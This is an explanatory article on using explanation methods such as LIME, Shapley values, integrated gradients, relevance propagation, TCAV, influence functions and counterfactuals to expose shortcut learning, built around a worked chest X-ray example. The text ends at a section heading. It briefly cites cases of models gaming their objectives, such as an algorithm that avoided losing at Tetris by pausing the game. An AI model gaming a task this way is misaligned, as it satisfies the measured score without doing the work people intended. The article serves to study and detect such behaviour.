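# Using explanation methods to evaluate AI models beyond precision and recall

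## What do precision and recall leave out?

Explanation methods try to show why an AI model gave a particular output in a form that people can follow, such as a map of the parts of a picture that mattered. They are needed because most of today's AI relies on neural networks. A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer by reading those numbers.

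Explanations can help evaluators decide whether a model is fit for its job. Evaluators mostly decide this by scoring the model's outputs against known correct answers. But a model can score well by relying on a coincidental pattern in the data, and an explanation may reveal this before anyone deploys it.

The standard counts come from classification, where a model assigns each input to a category. Suppose a model looks at chest X-rays and answers "disease" or "no disease". An answer of "disease" is a true positive if the patient is sick and a false positive, or false alarm, if not. An answer of "no disease" is a false negative if the patient is sick and a true negative if not. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Here it is for a model, A, on 1,000 X-rays of which 200 show disease:

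| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| A answers "disease" | 180 | 20 |
| A answers "no disease" | 20 | 780 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all the positive cases in the data, here the 200 sick patients, that the model finds. Writing TP, FP and FN for true positives, false positives and false negatives:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{180}{200} = 0.9 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{180}{200} = 0.9$$

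Either number is easy to inflate alone. A model that flags all 1,000 images has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of only 0.2. People therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller number when they are far apart:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The model that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.33. Model A gets 0.9.

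### Two models with the same scores

Model A's answers depend on how the lungs look. Imagine a second model, B, whose answers depend on a small metal tag that one hospital puts on patients before a scan. In these 1,000 images the tag appears on 180 of the sick patients and 20 of the healthy ones, perhaps because that hospital takes the serious cases. B answers "disease" whenever there is a tag in the picture. That gives 180 true positives and 20 false alarms, so B has the same confusion matrix as A, and the same precision, recall and F1. (The example is invented, though not far-fetched: Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan.)

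Suppose both models are moved to a hospital that uses no tags, where again 200 of 1,000 patients are sick. B relies only on the tags, so it answers "no disease" every time. Its recall is 0, and its precision is undefined because there are no positive answers to divide by. A still scores 0.9 as long as diseased lungs look the same there. At a hospital that tags everybody, B would flag everybody, with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.2.

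A spurious signal is an input feature, such as the tag, that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection with the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious signal. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use, as when a hospital without tags starts using the model.

Whether a signal is spurious depends on what people want the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the model is meant to judge by the bird, but if it is meant to judge by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's shape is spurious. The paper also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds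 do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is an artefact of how someone gathered them. The hospital tag is closer to the signature. Either kind of correlation can lead to a shortcut, and no score shows which features ought to count.

### Why the test set cannot separate them

Model builders usually split one collection of data at random, then train on one part and test on the other. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., with respect to the training data. This test catches a model that merely memorised its training images, since it will fail on new ones, but not a model that relies on the tag, because about nine in ten of the sick patients have the tag in both parts. A bigger test set from the same source would only measure the two scores of 0.9 more precisely. *Reproducibility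 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that the validation data developers use to choose between candidate models often carry the same correlations, so a shortcut can look good at that stage too.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a toy problem, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement (an i.i.d. test). When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by location. At least two other rules would have passed the same i.i.d. test, one based on shape and one on the number of white pixels,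 since the moons were smaller. Most people would call shape the intended solution, but nothing in the training data indicates that.

Models sometimes use a shortcut because it improves their predictions. Doctors' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, for example, may reflect knowledge that is not in the photograph, and a model then has to use them to get the best i.i.d. score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that training can often produce either A or B with equally good scores. They call a procedure underspecified if it responds only to the score and so returns one of the two arbitrarily. They trained models repeatedly with the same data and design, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting point. I.i.d. performance stayed level from run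 to run, while behaviour on purpose-built stress tests varied. They found signs of this in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The problem is therefore not limited to bad data, because even when a model like A is available and scores as well as any other, the usual routine does not guarantee that training will produce it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, performance on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do well on unfamiliar data.

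The 1,000 X-rays do contain evidence against B, because B misses all twenty sick patients who have no tag. An evaluator who sorted the images by tag and computed recall separately would get 1.0 for the tagged patients and 0 for the others. But the evaluator must first suspect the tag, and the data must include some patients who break the pattern. If every sick patient and no healthy patient had a tag, sorting would not help. Comparing A with B image by image is also of limited help. Each model misses 20 sick patients and raises 20 false alarms, so they can disagree on at most 80 of the 1,000 images, and a disagreement does not show which model depends on the lungs.

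### The horse that could count

Psychologists ran into the same problem more than a century ago. Wilhelm von Osten, a schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). When Hans had to tap out a number on a card, 98% of his 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, and 8% of 49 were right if the questioner did not.

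Next, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. It answered 89% of questions correctly in the 56 trials where it still managed to see the questioner, but only two correctly in the 35 where it certainly could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. They bent slightly forward after asking a question, and when the taps reached the right number, their heads jerked up slightly and the horse stopped. The movement was so small that onlookers who did not know about it never noticed it. Pfungst reports that anyone could make the horse respond at will by giving the sign deliberately, and that the horse failed when questioners suppressed it.

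Clever Hans's ordinary demonstrations were all i.i.d. tests. The questioner always knew the answer, so the cue always accompanied the question, and a thousand more demonstrations would also have succeeded. Machine-learning researchers now use the term "Clever Hans effect" when a model gets good test scores by using a shortcut to reach correct outputs.

### When there is more than one right answer

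The outputs discussed so far have each been one of two words. Many systems do more complex tasks, meaning here that the output has many parts, several answers are acceptable, or several routes lead to the same answer. In object detection, a model draws a box around each object in a picture, and precision and recall depend on how closely the evaluator requires a box to fit. A written medical report makes dozens of statements that differ greatly in importance, but if the evaluator only counts omissions, a missed tumour counts the same as a missed old fracture. In a game, many sequences of moves win, and a model can sometimes avoid losing while hardly playing. Geirhos and colleagues cite an algorithm that learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

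Precision and recall can rank a wrong translation above a correct one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, discuss the sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope". The English doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires a choice, so *El doctor perdió un estetoscopio* and *La doctora perdió un estetoscopio* are both correct. Suppose the evaluator has only the feminine version as a reference and counts matching words. Precision is then the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced. The masculine version matches on three words out of five, so it scores 0.6 on both. *La doctora perdió un teléfono*, which says the doctor lost a telephone, matches on four and scores 0.8.

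More reference translations would fix that ranking, but they would not show why the model wrote *el*. It may use the masculine for any person of unknown gender, as Spanish often does, or it may have linked the masculine to the medical profession. Lee and colleagues point out that the translation is the same either way, though the difference would matter a good deal to someone worried about bias.

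Even a hard task can leave room for shortcuts. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports an experiment with VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and objects in videos. After extra training on 10,000 questions of the same type, a video model's score rose by 20.4 points. Without the video, its score still rose by 18.8 points. The model could get nearly the whole gain from regularities in the questions and answers, such as which counts come up most often.

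Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can also learn shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalises a set-up in which an irrelevant visual cue accompanies a particular instruction throughout training, and the robot comes to rely on the cue instead of the instruction. Tests that keep the same pairs cannot reveal this, but a test that gives the instruction for one task with the cue for another can. The robot then attempts either the instructed task or the one paired with the cue, and the share of these mismatched trials in which it follows the cue directly measures the shortcut. As with the hospital tag, though, someone has to think of the cue before they can design the test.

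### What an explanation consists of

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms people can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. This definition is broad, and explanations differ a lot in what an evaluator can learn from them. Most come from post hoc methods, which people apply to a model after training.

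An attribution assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For images, these numbers are usually shown as a heatmap, and a good heatmap for model B would be bright over the tag and dark over the lungs. A concept-based explanation estimates how much the output depends on an idea that people can name, such as "metal tag" or "cloudy lung". A heatmap only marks a patch of pixels, so the evaluator has to decide what is in it.

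Example-based explanations point to other cases, such as the training images that most influenced an answer or that are most typical of a category. If the images behind B's answers had nothing in common except a tag, that would be good reason to suspect that B relies on the tag. A counterfactual explanation gives a minimally changed input that would flip the answer, which for B would be the same X-ray with the tag erased. Nauta and colleagues do not treat counterfactuals as a separate type because, they argue, counterfactuals answer a different question but take the same forms as other explanations. The question matters more to an evaluator than the form, so it makes sense to treat counterfactuals separately.

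Other explanations describe the inside of the network or come from the model's own words. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as a group of units that respond to metal tags and their connections to the answer "disease". A self-explanation, which only models that produce language can give, is the model's own statement of how it reached an answer, such as "there is a shadow in the lower left lung". This statement can be wrong, like any other output.

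Explanations can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the whole model. A heatmap that highlights the tag on one X-ray is local evidence, and it doesn't show how B handles the other 999. The claim that B answers "disease" whenever there is a tag is global because it covers all the X-rays. Evaluators generally want global claims, but Nauta and colleagues surveyed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020 and found that most methods explain single outputs. Someone then has to build the global claim from many local explanations. Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Delzer and Bender use, helps by sorting large numbers of heatmaps into clusters, in the hope that images on which the model follows different rules will fall into different clusters.

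Explanations are useful for this only if they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible, or convincing to a person, without being faithful. Suppose one heatmap for model B is bright over the lungs and another is bright over the tag. A radiologist would find the lung map sensible and the tag map absurd, but the tag map is the faithful one. An evaluator who preferred sensible-looking explanations would discard the evidence of the shortcut. Trusting whatever looks strange is no better, because, as Nauta and colleagues note, an odd explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and an evaluator can't tell which by looking at it. Even so, one in three of the papers they surveyed supported its method only with selected examples.

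Von Osten thought that Hans had extraordinary hearing and could pick up a question that a person only spoke inwardly. This was plausible, and he tested it. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, by closing his own nose and mouth or covering the horse's ears, and all 28 right when he left a path for it. Pfungst repeated both kinds of test, and Hans kept answering correctly even when, on von Osten's theory, he could hear nothing. Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even in his head. Pfungst attributed the earlier results to autosuggestion, since von Osten had expected the horse to fail in the blocked trials and his head had presumably moved accordingly.

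## How is a model diagnosed with an explanation?

Pfungst found Hans's cue by watching the questioners, then confirmed it by giving the sign himself and by having questioners suppress it. Diagnosing a model with explanations works in roughly the same way. An evaluator computes explanations for some of the model's outputs and looks for a recurring pattern. The pattern suggests a hypothesis about what the model uses, such as "it relies on the metal tag". The evaluator then tests the hypothesis by intervening on an input or an internal activation (one of the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Next, the evaluator measures how much of the model's performance depends on the signal. Someone who knows the task also has to decide whether the model should be using that signal.

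### Model B written out

It helps to try the methods on a model whose workings are fully known. Suppose model B, from the X-ray example, computes a score from two features, the tag and an opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung). Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{tag} + 1 \times \text{opacity} - 1.5$$

B answers "disease" if the score is above 0. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that every sick patient has an opacity and no healthy patient does. The 1,000 test images then fall into four groups:

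| Patients | Tag | Opacity | Score | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 sick | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | disease |
| 20 healthy | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | disease |
| 20 sick | 0 | 1 | -0.5 | no disease |
| 780 healthy | 0 | 0 | -1.5 | no disease |

B's answer equals the tag in every row. B responds to the lungs, but too weakly for them ever to change its answer.

For a patient with both features, the score of 2.5 is the sum of 3 from the tag, 1 from the opacity and the constant -1.5. Erasing the tag lowers the score to -0.5 and flips the answer to negative. Erasing the opacity lowers it to 1.5, so the answer stays positive. The opacity's contribution still has some meaning, because if the hospital lowered the threshold from 0 to -1, an opacity alone would be enough for a positive answer.

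Real networks can't be read directly the way this formula can. An image classifier takes in many thousands of pixel values, none of them labeled "tag", and passes them through many layers. The methods described below recover something like the 3 and the 1, or the two erasures, from such a model.

### Choosing the outputs

A model's correct outputs need explaining as well as the mistakes many evaluators would start with, because a shortcut can produce correct outputs. None of the 20 sick patients B misses has a tag, so the only positive contribution on those images is the 1 from the lungs. An evaluator who examined only those images would conclude that B uses the right part of the image but is too cautious. The tag's contribution appears in the 180 correct positives and is clearest in the 20 false alarms, where nothing else raises the score.

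If the evaluator already suspects a particular signal, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise computing attributions on inputs that contain it, for the output class it goes with. For B, that means tagged X-rays and the answer "disease". If the evaluator doesn't suspect a particular signal, they need a varied sample. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, propose an algorithm that picks a small set of cases whose explanations are representative and overlap as little as possible. Alternatively, the evaluator can explain every output and have a computer sort the results, as in Spectral Relevance Analysis.

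### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' main proposal is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It makes many copies of the picture with random patches greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the list of patches left visible. This formula, the local surrogate, is the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

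$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the original picture and $z$ is an altered copy of it. The list $z'$ uses 1s and 0s to record which patches that copy kept. The surrogate $g$ comes from a family $G$ of simple formulas, usually weighted sums. The squared term measures how badly the surrogate predicts the model's output. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is smaller for copies further from the original, as measured by a distance $D$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complicated surrogates, and in practice Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of patches in the formula.

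Suppose the tag and the opacity each fill one patch, and greying out a patch removes the feature. The four possible copies then have scores of 2.5, 1.5, -0.5 and -1.5, and the surrogate $-1.5 + 3z'_{\text{tag}} + z'_{\text{opacity}}$ fits them exactly. LIME therefore recovers the weights of 3 and 1. But an evaluator may only be able to see B's yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0. The surrogate that fits those exactly has a weight of 1 on the tag and 0 on the opacity. Both results are right, but they explain different outputs, so anyone reporting an attribution should state which output it explains.

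LIME can only explain a prediction by which patches of the image are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which LIME cannot explain because every patch is sepia. LIME's weighted sum may also fit the model poorly, even on images close to the original. The evaluator can check for this second problem by measuring how well the weighted sum predicts the model's output on the altered copies.

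### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to input features. Imagine starting with no features and adding them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. Since the change can depend on which features are already there, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

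$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a subset without feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ are added before $i$. For B there are two orders, and the tag adds 3 in both, so its Shapley value is 3. The opacity's Shapley value is 1.

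The averaging matters when features interact. If a model scores an image 1 when the tag and the opacity are both present and 0 otherwise, whichever feature is added second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. A model that adds 0.5 for each feature gives the same two values on the same image, so one value per feature cannot show that the first model's score depends on having both features. Erasing the tag lowers the first model's score to 0 and the second's to 0.5.

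Lundberg and Lee show that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions plus a constant for the starting point sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. They also show that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the altered copies are given particular weights, which differ from those Ribeiro and colleagues chose. Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation, since even twenty patches have more than a million subsets, so software estimates the average from a sample.

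Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the method also has to define "absent". Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, uses the model's average output given the known features. If the features are independent and the model is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Both features average 0.2 in the 1,000 X-rays, so for a patient with both, the tag contributes $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ and the opacity contributes $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. Adding these to the average score, -0.7, gives the patient's score of 2.5.

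But the tag and the opacity are strongly correlated, because 180 of the 200 tagged patients have an opacity and 180 of the 200 patients with an opacity have the tag. Conditional averages take this correlation into account. With them, the values become 1.7 for the tag and 1.5 for the opacity, as if B relied on the two almost equally. A spurious signal is always correlated with other features that predict the label, so an evaluator looking for a shortcut should find out which kind of average the software uses.

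### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Two other common methods use the network's internals. The simplest attribution of this kind is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. It can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason the output is 1.

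Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole way from a neutral starting input, called the baseline, to the actual one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's output, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $x_i$ a single pixel or feature. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to $x$. In the example of the flat function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the correct value. For B, with neither feature present in the baseline, the gradients are 3 and 1 along the whole path, so the attributions are also 3 and 1. Their sum, 4, is the difference between the score at the input (2.5) and at the baseline (-1.5). Sundararajan and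 colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds generally. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 runs.

The baseline for images is usually a black picture. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then zero for every black pixel, even if the network relies on it. Metal looks white on an X-ray, so the method could give attribution to B's tag, but it would give none to a black mark. The method also needs a score that varies smoothly. B's yes-or-no answer changes only at the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

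Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the method behind the heatmaps of Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

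$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in one layer, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ in the previous layer to unit $j$. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output. B has a single layer, so LRP divides its score of 2.5 only once, in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives the tag 1.875 and the opacity 0.625. These values differ from the earlier contributions because LRP divides the score itself, while integrated gradients divide the change from the baseline.

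Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input, because the attributions depend on how each network is wired. This might matter less to someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its outputs.

Attributions can also be negative. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiling faces in pictures with a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling ones. In one picture of an unsmiling person, the LRP heatmap showed the mouth counting towards "not smiling", as it should, and a bold watermark counting against it. A heatmap that displayed only positive values would have hidden the watermark's effect.

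### Where, but not what

Because a heatmap only marks a patch of pixels, different causes can produce similar heatmaps. If the tag lay over the lung, the heatmap would highlight the same pixels whether B relied on the tag or the opacity. It would also look much the same whether B relied on the tag's shape, its brightness or the letters printed on it.

A signal spread over the whole image is even harder to see. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes slightly brighter X-rays and the model relies on that brightness. Every pixel then contributes a little, so the heatmap is faint all over, with no particular spot to investigate. Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions could pick up a hospital tag or a striped pattern when the evaluator knew what to look for, but were less effective for a blurred background. Delzer and Bender point out that two such signals, such as background texture and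 a colour cast, can overlap across the whole image, and a person looking at the heatmap cannot separate them.

### Testing a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) propose Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which tests how a network responds to a concept instead of to a place in the picture. The evaluator feeds the network a set of pictures that show the concept (the paper uses as few as 30) and a set of random pictures. At a chosen layer $l$, each picture produces a list of activations, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. A simple classifier finds a flat boundary between the two sets of points. The concept activation vector, $v_C^l$, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, and moving along it makes the activations more like those for the concept $C$.

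The next step is to see what a small move in that direction does to the score for a class $k$, such as "disease":

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l \qquad \text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

$f_l(x)$ stands for the activations and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the score. $S$ is positive if the move raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in $X_k$, the set of all inputs labelled $k$, for which $S$ is positive.

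Random pictures would also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no consistent effect.

TCAV can test for concepts that a heatmap can't show. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a concept may be encoded across the entire image. An evaluator could therefore test "bright scan" as easily as "metal tag". The result also applies to a whole class. However, the evaluator has to think of a concept before testing it, and the score doesn't show where in the image the concept is.

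The score also depends only on the sign of $S$. Suppose B has a layer with one activation for the tag and one for the opacity. The sensitivities are 3 for the tag and 1 for the opacity on every image, including images that contain neither, so both concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1.0. An evaluator who saw only the scores would think the two mattered equally. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size of the sensitivity, which would be essential for B.

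The choice of example pictures can cause another error. If most of the tagged pictures come from sick patients and most of the untagged ones from healthy patients, the boundary between the two sets will partly separate sick from healthy, and the "tag" vector will point partly towards opacity. Delzer and Bender therefore say that both sets usually need to come from the same class. For the X-rays, that would mean comparing the 180 tagged sick patients with the 20 untagged sick patients.

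### Tracing an output to its training data

Influence functions look for the source of an output in the training data. They estimate how the output would have changed if one training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train again, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use an approximation from statistics:

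$$\mathcal{I}(z, t) = -\,g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $z$ is a training example and $t$ is the test case. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and the gradients $g_z$ and $g_t$ describe how the loss on $z$ and $t$ changes with each of the model's parameters. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last factor, $g_z$, describes the training example's effect on the parameters. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss on the training data curves around the parameters' trained values. Multiplying by its inverse gives how far the parameters would move, taking into account that moving them also changes the loss on the other examples. The first factor, $g_t$, converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test case. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ changes the loss on the test case by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

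Some researchers reverse the sign, which makes the numbers more intuitive. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its answer.

The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss surface with a single lowest point, but the loss surfaces of neural networks don't have this shape. Koh and Liang first checked the estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits that satisfies the assumption. For each of the 500 most influential examples, they retrained the classifier without that example, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. They report that the estimates remain useful for neural networks, though without the same guarantee.

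The output is a ranked list of training examples that doesn't show what they have in common. For a tagged sick patient, the top of B's list would presumably be other tagged sick patients. The evaluator might notice the tags, or might notice that all the lungs are cloudy and feel reassured. A false alarm, in which B flags a healthy patient with a tag, would be a better test case. If the training images that contributed most to that prediction are again of tagged sick patients, they share the tag with the test case but not the cloudy lungs.

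### Counterfactuals

If $d$ measures the distance between two inputs, the counterfactual for an input $x$ is the solution of

$$x^{*} = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{answer}(x') \neq \text{answer}(x)$$

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses counterfactual explanations as a way for people to understand, contest or alter automated decisions about them. Someone refused a loan may care more about what would have changed the decision than about how much each input contributed to it.

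For an X-ray with both features, the counterfactual has to change the tag, because no change to the lungs would flip B's answer. If the tag could fade gradually, it would have to fade to less than a sixth of its full strength, because $3 \times \frac{1}{6} + 1 - 1.5 = 0$. The counterfactual therefore shows directly that the answer depends on the tag, which the contributions of 3 and 1 only suggest. But it does not indicate that the opacity contributes anything.

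The formula needs extra conditions for real images. The nearest image that changes a network's answer may differ from the original only by noise too faint to see, known as an adversarial perturbation. Such an image meets the definition but gives a radiologist no useful information. Methods for images therefore have to keep the changed image realistic, usually with a second model that generates images, so the result depends on what that model can generate.

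### From single heatmaps to strategies

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the clustering method that Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, looks for patterns across many heatmaps. It works as follows.

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every input of interest, such as all the X-rays of sick patients.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the calculation and makes the statistics more reliable.
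3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Decide how many groups there are, and pass them to a person for inspection.

Delzer and Bender spell out the mathematics of the third step. The similarity of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ can be

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. Similarities between heatmaps that are not near neighbours count as 0. The result is a network of heatmaps in which similar ones have strong links. If $S$ is the table of similarities and $D$ a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the graph Laplacian is $L = I - D^{-1}S$. Its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, and heatmaps connected by strong links end up close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then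 separate the groups.

The eigenvalues also indicate how many groups to expect. If the network consisted of exactly two unconnected parts, two eigenvalues would be 0 and the third would be larger. Real groups are rarely so separate, but a few eigenvalues near 0 followed by a jump, called an eigengap, suggest about as many groups as there are eigenvalues near 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues also use a method called t-SNE to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions so that people can see the clusters, but this step is optional.

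SpRAy should find two clusters in the heatmaps for B's 200 sick patients. The larger has 180 heatmaps with a bright spot on the tag and a weaker patch on the lung, and the smaller has 20 with only the patch. The evaluator opens a few X-rays from each cluster, sees a piece of metal under every bright spot, and hypothesizes that B uses the tag in the larger cluster. This hypothesis is the evaluator's interpretation, since SpRAy only groups the heatmaps.

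One strategy can also produce more than one cluster. SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, so if some patients wore the tag on the left and others on the right, the tag would produce two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a source tag formed separate clusters for upright and wide photographs in a classifier of horse pictures.

Analysts can also cluster relevance maps from deeper layers, though people can't view these maps as pictures. Delzer and Bender recommend this for signals that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour, because deeper layers often represent them separately. They found that SpRAy works less well with complex features and very small groups.

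### Testing the hypothesis

The simplest way to test the evaluator's guess is to remove the tag from images that have it and add it to images that don't. If the guess is right, removing the tag should change B's answers from "disease" to "no disease", and adding it should do the reverse.

Adding the tag is useful because removal alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the altered picture is unlike the network's training images. A blank rectangle in place of the tag could have that effect, which the evaluator can check by blanking out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere. The answer could also stay the same even though the model uses the tag. If the hospital's name were printed next to the tag and the model had learned both cues, either one could be enough to produce the same answer, so the evaluator would have to remove both together.

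Adebayo and colleagues turn the addition test into a number, the spurious score. They take inputs that lack the signal and that the model doesn't assign to the suspect class, add the signal, and count how many move into that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{answer with signal added} = j \;\big|\; \text{answer without it} \neq j\big)$$

where $j$ is the class that goes with the signal. In their experiments they called a model spurious if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. B answers "no disease" for all 800 untagged patients and would answer "disease" for every one of them after somebody pasted in a tag, so its spurious score is 1.0.

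An evaluator cannot cut a colour cast or a scan's slight extra brightness out of an image, but can intervene on the model's activations instead. Delzer and Bender describe a method for correcting models that takes the concept activation vector of an unwanted signal and sets every image's activations to the same value along that direction. The same method could serve as a test, since the model's answers should change if they depended on the signal. Its weakness is that the direction may also carry part of a legitimate feature, in which case the test removes some of that feature as well as some of the signal.

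The effect on performance then shows how much the shortcut contributed to the model's scores. Suppose the evaluator digitally removes all 200 tags and pastes them onto the images of 200 patients chosen at random, so that the tags no longer predict who is sick. On average, 40 of the 200 tagged patients are sick, so B's precision falls from 0.9 to 40/200, or 0.2, and its recall also falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Model A, which uses the lungs, still gets 0.9 for both. The test distinguishes two models that had identical scores on the original images, but only because the evaluator knew to move the tags.

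### Who decides that a signal is spurious?

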